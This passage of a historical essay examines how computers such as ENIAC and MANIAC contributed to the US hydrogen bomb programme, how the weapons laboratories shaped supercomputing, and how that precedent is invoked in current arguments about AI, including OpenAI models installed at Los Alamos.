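Popular histories often describe a single heroic calculation. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Computing and the Manhattan Project* (2014), for example, MANIAC, along with the IAS machine and ENIAC, did the engineering calculations for the bomb in sixty straight days of processing during the summer of 1951.

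MANIAC cannot have done this, because it did not run until the following March. The mistake probably arose because the Princeton machine was also called MANIAC at times. That machine began calculating in the summer of 1951, so it is the more likely candidate for a long run then.

The surviving accounts do not show which design the sixty-day run would have been for. Mark's dates rule out the full Super problem, which was not put on the IAS machine until 1953. A part of the Teller–Ulam design is possible, but Wheeler's group, which was working on that design in the same town, did its computing in New York and Washington because the IAS machine was not good enough. It is safer to credit Mike to a year of work on several machines.

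### Ideas or machines

Mark believed that a shortage of computing power had held the programme back. He wrote that the phrase "when high-speed computing machinery becomes available" recurred in reports on thermonuclear problems between 1946 and 1950, but that by 1951 "the log-jam in computing resources was rapidly breaking." As evidence, he cited how long one standard implosion calculation took to run.

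| Year | Equipment | Time from decision to result | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | IBM 601 punched-card machines | 3 months | 9 months |
| 1947 | IBM 601 punched-card machines | 2 months | 5 months |
| 1950 | IBM 602 punched-card machines | 1½ months | 2 months |
| 1952 | MANIAC | 2 days | 2–3 days |

The gain between 1945 and 1947 came entirely from better methods, since the equipment was the same. The later gain was far larger. Each hydrogen bomb design needed several calculations of this size, and designers had to change things and try again. Twenty such runs, each depending on the one before, would have taken two and a half years on the punched-card machines of 1950 and 40 days on MANIAC. By comparison, Mike went from approval to explosion in under 17 months.

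Mark claimed that the bomb would have taken "many more years" without the new machines, not that it would have been impossible. He had reason to blame slow progress on a shortage of computers, because he had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos and Teller had accused the laboratory's leaders of failing to support the hydrogen bomb. But the specific times in his table support his claim.

Rhodes, in *Dark Sun*, puts more weight on Teller's attachment to the Super, which he treats as a major obstacle. Mark himself gave evidence for this view in an interview that Fitzpatrick quotes, recalling that the drawings of the Super "did not really change from 1945 to 1951". Some ingredients of a better design were available much earlier. Fitzpatrick traces the scheme tested in George to a proposal that von Neumann and Fuchs had made by 1946. A faster computer probably would not have supplied the missing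 idea, since a machine could be used to show that the Super would fizzle but not to work out what to build instead.

In 1946 Teller proposed an alternative to the Super, later called the Alarm Clock, and Richtmyer calculated its performance by hand. The most favourable version would have weighed 40 to 100 tons, and the laboratory soon put the design aside. Ulam remembered that by January 1951 Teller was convinced the Super might not work, and the results of the 1950 calculations are the obvious reason. If Los Alamos had owned a MANIAC in 1947, it might have given up on the Super sooner and looked harder for an alternative, though the hand calculations of 1950 did not need such a machine.

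The two explanations fit different periods. Until early 1951 the programme lacked a workable idea, and more computing would have helped mainly by showing that the existing one would not work. Once Ulam and Teller had the new design, the speed of calculation largely determined how soon the laboratory could turn it into a device. As well as getting faster computers, Los Alamos increased its staff of theorists from 22 at the end of 1949 to 45 two years later, and most of the laboratory worked a six-day week. In August 1950 Teller and Wheeler had called theoretical analysis the major bottleneck, and blamed both a "shortage of the right men" and the lack of machines.

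The Soviet Union took six years to go from its first atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb roughly comparable to Mike, only about a year less than the United States. It tested that bomb, which reached a few megatons, in November 1955, and its physicists had known since 1952 that a bomb of that power was possible. Physics and History compares the seven years the United States took with the four years between the first Soviet atomic bomb and the Soviet hydrogen bomb test of August 1953, but the 1953 bomb did not use the Teller–Ulam principle, and its yield was a small fraction of Mike's. Neither comparison shows whether a country with fewer computers would have been slower, because the dates do not indicate how much of the Soviet calculation was done by machine.

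## The episode as a precedent, from supercomputers to AI

### Dyson's bargain

Dyson makes the best-known version of the claim that weapons and computing advance each other. In *Turing's Cathedral* he writes that von Neumann's desire to build a computer accelerated the race for the hydrogen bomb, and that the race in turn accelerated the computer's development. He describes this as a deal von Neumann made in 1946 that gave scientists computers and the military bombs. Dyson thinks the deal has turned out well enough so far, because computers have spread rapidly and the bombs have not been used in war.

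There is good evidence that the hydrogen bomb program helped the development of the computer. The AEC was among the agencies that paid for the IAS machine, and Seidel notes that it underwrote the machine's completion at the suggestion of Bradbury, the Los Alamos director. The evidence that von Neumann's computer contributed to the bomb is weaker, because the IAS machine did not finish its first Super cases until 1953, after Mike had exploded, and its copy, MANIAC, was used for the Mike calculations only in their last months.

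Scientists did get computers for their research. In the summer of 1953 Fermi, Ulam and the physicist John Pasta used MANIAC to simulate a vibrating string whose parts did not respond in simple proportion to the forces on them. They expected the energy to spread evenly among the ways the string could vibrate. Instead, after a few thousand oscillations, almost all of it had returned to the vibration it started in. This unexpected result helped open a new field of study. Metropolis, Teller and three colleagues also used Monte Carlo sampling to calculate how densely packed particles behave, with a short program that physicists have since applied to many other systems.

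But the word "deal" suggests two sides with different aims, and von Neumann held both. In 1950 he wrote that "there should never have been any hesitation" about the hydrogen bomb, as quoted in The New York Review of Books. Its review of Dyson's book accepts the bargain and suggests that the computer was "conceived in sin". That judgement relies partly on the sixty-day run of 1951, whose connection with Mike is doubtful. Sullivan's (2012) review, also titled *Turing's Cathedral*, accepts the interplay too and calls thermonuclear modelling the machine's main purpose.

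Physics World's *Von Neumann's computer* (2012) is more critical. The reviewer objects that Dyson presents the IAS machine as the first practical computer, although EDSAC at the University of Cambridge was working about 18 months earlier. This is a little unfair, since Dyson writes that the Princeton machine was not the first computer, or even the second or third. More importantly, the reviewer argues that several groups were inventing computers at once, so without the IAS machine "we would be in much the same place today". The dates support this. According to the National Research Council, Britain led in building working electronic computers in the late 1940s, and three American machines that stored their own programs were running by the end of 1950.

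Physics World also calls the IAS design probably the most influential of its time, with well over a dozen copies. Weapons money may therefore have had more effect on which design spread than on whether computers would exist.

Rhodes gives computers a smaller part in *Dark Sun*, which is mainly about the bombs and the politics and spying around them. He blames much of the American delay on Teller's attachment to the Super, so a shortage of computers explains less of it in his account.

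### Who asked for the machines

Many accounts attribute the early computers to "military demand", a phrase that does not distinguish among the people who paid for a machine, those who asked for it and those who wanted to use it.

The Army paid for ENIAC because it wanted firing tables. According to the National Research Council, the Army's ballistics laboratory first funded a computer project at the National Cash Register company and turned down the University of Pennsylvania engineers who later built ENIAC. It changed its mind after the Navy took over the company's engineers to build codebreaking machines. The Super became ENIAC's first big problem because von Neumann suggested it as a test.

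Scientists were the first to push for the Super. Teller had pressed for it since 1942, and Richtmyer asked for a laboratory computer in 1947. Fitzpatrick argues that the American system of nuclear weapons research grew because particular people promoted it. She rejects technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic. The AEC, a civilian agency, funded the work and set limits on it. Truman's order in January 1950 was the first firm demand from the top of the government, and by then the theorists had been working on the problem for years.

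Scientists also took the lead in later weapons work. One person involved told the sociologist Donald MacKenzie that new designs mostly came from "technology push", and MacKenzie found several cases in which the designers apparently had to persuade the military that a development was necessary or possible. Los Alamos gained a rival in 1952, when a second weapons laboratory opened at Livermore, California, and each was under pressure not to fall behind the other.

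Companies also used military demand as an argument. Some IBM staff wanted the company to build electronic computers and looked to defence laboratories for proof that customers existed. During the Korean War they presented the IBM 701 as a contribution to the war effort and named it the Defense Calculator. In March 1953 Los Alamos received the first 701 to leave the company. The laboratory needed the computer, and its need also helped the IBM staff make their case.

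Codebreaking was also an important military use of early computers. According to the National Research Council, the National Security Agency was the main sponsor of the fastest computers for most of the 1950s. The weapons laboratories did not take a leading role until late in the decade. Codebreakers wanted machines that could sort and compare large amounts of data, while weapons designers wanted fast arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts.

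### How the calculations grew

In *The Influence of the Los Alamos and Livermore National Laboratories* (1991), MacKenzie studied whether the link between bombs and computers lasted. He later revised the work for a book (MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*). He explains that weapons programs of the 1980s still used Peierls's method of zones, or cells, and time steps, but by then designers wanted to follow more dimensions and more physics. The table gives his example.

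| | Early 1960s program | Late 1980s program |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 2 | 3 |
| Cells, with 50 divisions each way | 2,500 | 125,000 |
| Quantities stored per cell | 15 | 200 |
| Numbers held in memory | 37,500 | 25 million |
| Operations per cell per time step | 200 | 20,000 |
| Operations per time step | 500,000 | 2.5 billion |

MacKenzie took the figures of 200 and 20,000 operations from interviews at Livermore, so they are rough estimates, but the totals follow from them. The work in each step grew 5,000-fold, with a factor of 100 from the calculation in each cell and a factor of 50 from adding the third dimension. A supercomputer of the late 1980s, doing about a billion operations a second, needed two and a half seconds for each step.

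Dividing each dimension into 100 parts instead of 50 would multiply the memory and the work per step by eight. With the simple method described earlier, the Courant condition would also double the number of steps, so the whole calculation would take 16 times as long.

As computers grew more powerful, the length of a typical run hardly changed. Designers shared a central machine and ran their largest jobs overnight or at weekends, so they chose problems that would fit the time available. When a faster computer arrived, they added detail to their calculations until they had used up the extra capacity. The available machines therefore influenced how much computing designers wanted, as well as meeting their existing needs.

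Weapons work kept increasing the demand for computing, but the added computing improved the weapons less and less. MacKenzie reports that American weapons of the 1970s improved on those of the 1960s by a factor of about two, but that by the late 1980s even a 10 per cent improvement was hard to achieve.

### What the weapons laboratories changed

In the mid-1950s Livermore began paying manufacturers to build machines they would not otherwise have built. Teller and Sidney Fernbach, who ran the laboratory's computing, asked for one with transistors in place of vacuum tubes. Remington Rand won the contract for the computer, called LARC, with a bid of $2.85 million, but spent $19 million on it. By the time LARC was ready, it was only about twice as fast as a commercially available IBM computer.

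IBM offered Los Alamos a more ambitious machine, called Stretch, for less than it would cost to build. Eight Los Alamos staff members worked full-time on the design. Stretch was supposed to run Monte Carlo programs 240 times as fast as an earlier IBM model, the 704, but it ran Livermore's programs only 11 times as fast. To save time, it began work on later instructions before it had finished the current one. A Monte Carlo program often has to choose between two paths, and a wrong guess wasted the work already begun. Even so, IBM used many of the ideas from Stretch in its successful System/360 computers.

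The laboratories also helped by buying early. Livermore ordered a Control Data 6600, designed by Seymour Cray, well before it was finished, because the young company was short of money. MacKenzie's main conclusion is that the laboratories helped to define what a supercomputer was. They cared above all about floating-point speed, the rate of arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts, and Livermore's test programs became a common way to measure it. He thinks, though he admits nobody can test this, that very fast computers would have existed without the laboratories, but with less emphasis on floating-point speed.

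Their influence on the design of the machines was much smaller. They influenced some details, such as how the 6600 handled zeros. Their largest attempt, Control Data's STAR-100, went badly. It was a vector computer, which applies one instruction to a long list of numbers. Because weapons programs were secret, Livermore gave the designers a declassified sample to work from. The STAR-100 ran that sample seven times as fast as an earlier Control Data machine, and the contract required only five. But the sample contained none of the choices between paths that are common in real weapons programs, and Livermore managed to run only 12 of its several hundred programs on the machine.

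The designers' reliance on nuclear tests also made them cautious. Every computer program for weapons design contained approximations that they had checked against real explosions, and a completely new program would have needed new tests. The United States carried out about 40 tests a year in the 1960s but no more than 20 in any year after 1971. Designers preferred to improve old programs and buy computers that could run them. In the 1960s Livermore's specialists liked SOLOMON, a proposed computer with 1,024 simple processors working at once, but the AEC would not fund its development. In the late 1980s the laboratories still treated machines with many processors as experiments.

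Staff did not always agree on what they needed. Cameron (2017), in *Purchasing Power*, summarises a historical study of Los Alamos's search for a new supercomputer in the mid-1960s, which found that negotiations between computing experts and users were contentious. This is another reason to be wary of treating the needs of weapons work as agreed requirements that manufacturers only had to meet.

As other customers appeared, the laboratories lost their bargaining power. IBM sold eight Stretch computers, four of them for nuclear research and development. By about 1990 customers had installed 147 machines of the Cray X-MP family, while Los Alamos and Livermore typically bought around ten of each generation.

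MacKenzie expected the end of the Cold War to reduce support for weapons design, and saw a chance for the laboratories to explore new kinds of computer. The laboratories did adopt new kinds of computer, but their need for computing grew. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, and Webster and Nicholas, two Los Alamos managers, write that maintaining weapons without tests created an "unprecedented requirement" for computing power. They have an interest in saying so, but the calculations did become very large. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *50 Years of Computation* (2002) describes a simulation of the first stage of a hydrogen bomb that ran for 492 hours on 1,000 processors, equivalent to 56 years on one processor.

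### The precedent in arguments about AI

In his essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with the step from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb. He made the comparison to show the size of the jump. Mike was roughly 700 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima and came seven years later.

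The comparison does not depend on ENIAC or MANIAC, but their history complicates it, because the jump to the hydrogen bomb required a new idea that the computers of the time could not produce. Aschenbrenner would answer that AI can do research itself, which is a real difference. ENIAC could only carry out arithmetic that people had already specified, whereas scientists at Los Alamos now use AI to suggest new compounds and materials to test.

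That detail comes from Joshua Keating's Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), which makes the most direct use of the computing history. Keating cites ENIAC and MANIAC as early examples of a "symbiotic relationship" between advanced computing and American nuclear weapons, and presents Los Alamos's partnership with OpenAI as the latest. In May 2025 OpenAI staff, with an armed escort, brought one of the company's models to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases. The laboratory installed it on a supercomputer called Venado. Later that year the National Nuclear Security Administration, which now oversees the weapons laboratories, announced that OpenAI's models were running there on a classified network (NNSA (2025)).

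Physicists used computers to study the Super because the only alternative was a full-scale explosion. For much the same reason, their successors use simulations, and now AI, to check weapons that the United States no longer tests. But they can learn from records of more than 1,000 past explosions, while the physicists of 1945 had no data from a hydrogen bomb test.

Officials usually invoke a broader history. The Genesis Mission is a US government programme to use AI to speed up research at the national laboratories. Keating quotes the executive order that launched it as calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". That is an argument for national mobilisation based on the atomic bomb project. The early computers would be a weaker example, since much of the progress came from a few scientists borrowing time on other people's machines.

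Some of the people Keating met at Los Alamos distrust the comparison. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, thinks it is a mistake to describe AI as a weapon or its development as an arms race. His deputy, Geoff Fairchild, points out that in the early nuclear years only a handful of people understood the work, and governments could control the supply of uranium and plutonium. Much AI development happens in the open. Von Neumann's computer was more like AI than like the bomb in this respect, because he shared the design freely and others copied it.

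Aric Hagberg, who leads the laboratory's computational sciences division, told Keating that "for the very first time" Los Alamos was not in a leadership role on a really big scale. He is right about the scale, but the laboratory has often followed others. It borrowed punched-card machines from business in 1944 and ENIAC from the Army in 1945. It also relied on SEAC, the National Bureau of Standards' computer, for hydrogen bomb calculations before MANIAC was ready.

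The larger change is who has the money. In the 1950s, IBM looked for a backer for Stretch that could afford the new technology. Its project manager, quoted by Seidel, later testified that he did not recall thinking "any others were in a position to do it". Keating reports that private companies now develop the most advanced AI for commercial customers, and the government adapts it afterwards. The Genesis Mission's $320 million is modest in a field where one supercomputer can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

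Dongarra, Reed and Gannon (2026), in *Ride the Wave, Build the Future*, argue that advanced computing now centres on the giant commercial systems built for AI, and that this is reshaping the hardware and software available to science. The shift extends to the weapons laboratories. Los Alamos's next two supercomputers, Mission and Vision, will use a platform from the chipmaker Nvidia (NNSA, 2026). The precedent therefore gives little support to the claim that AI needs a weapons programme to fund its progress, and more to the expectation that weapons programmes will adopt powerful general-purpose computing wherever it comes from.

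Companies still see some value in having the laboratories as customers. IBM sold Stretch to Los Alamos below cost, partly to gain the expertise of the laboratory's staff, and Cray's company lent the laboratory its first Cray-1 free for six months in 1976. Clark's *The US DOE accelerates its approach to equipping national labs* reports that Nvidia, AMD and Oracle have now agreed to pay part of the cost of new AI supercomputers for the national laboratories.
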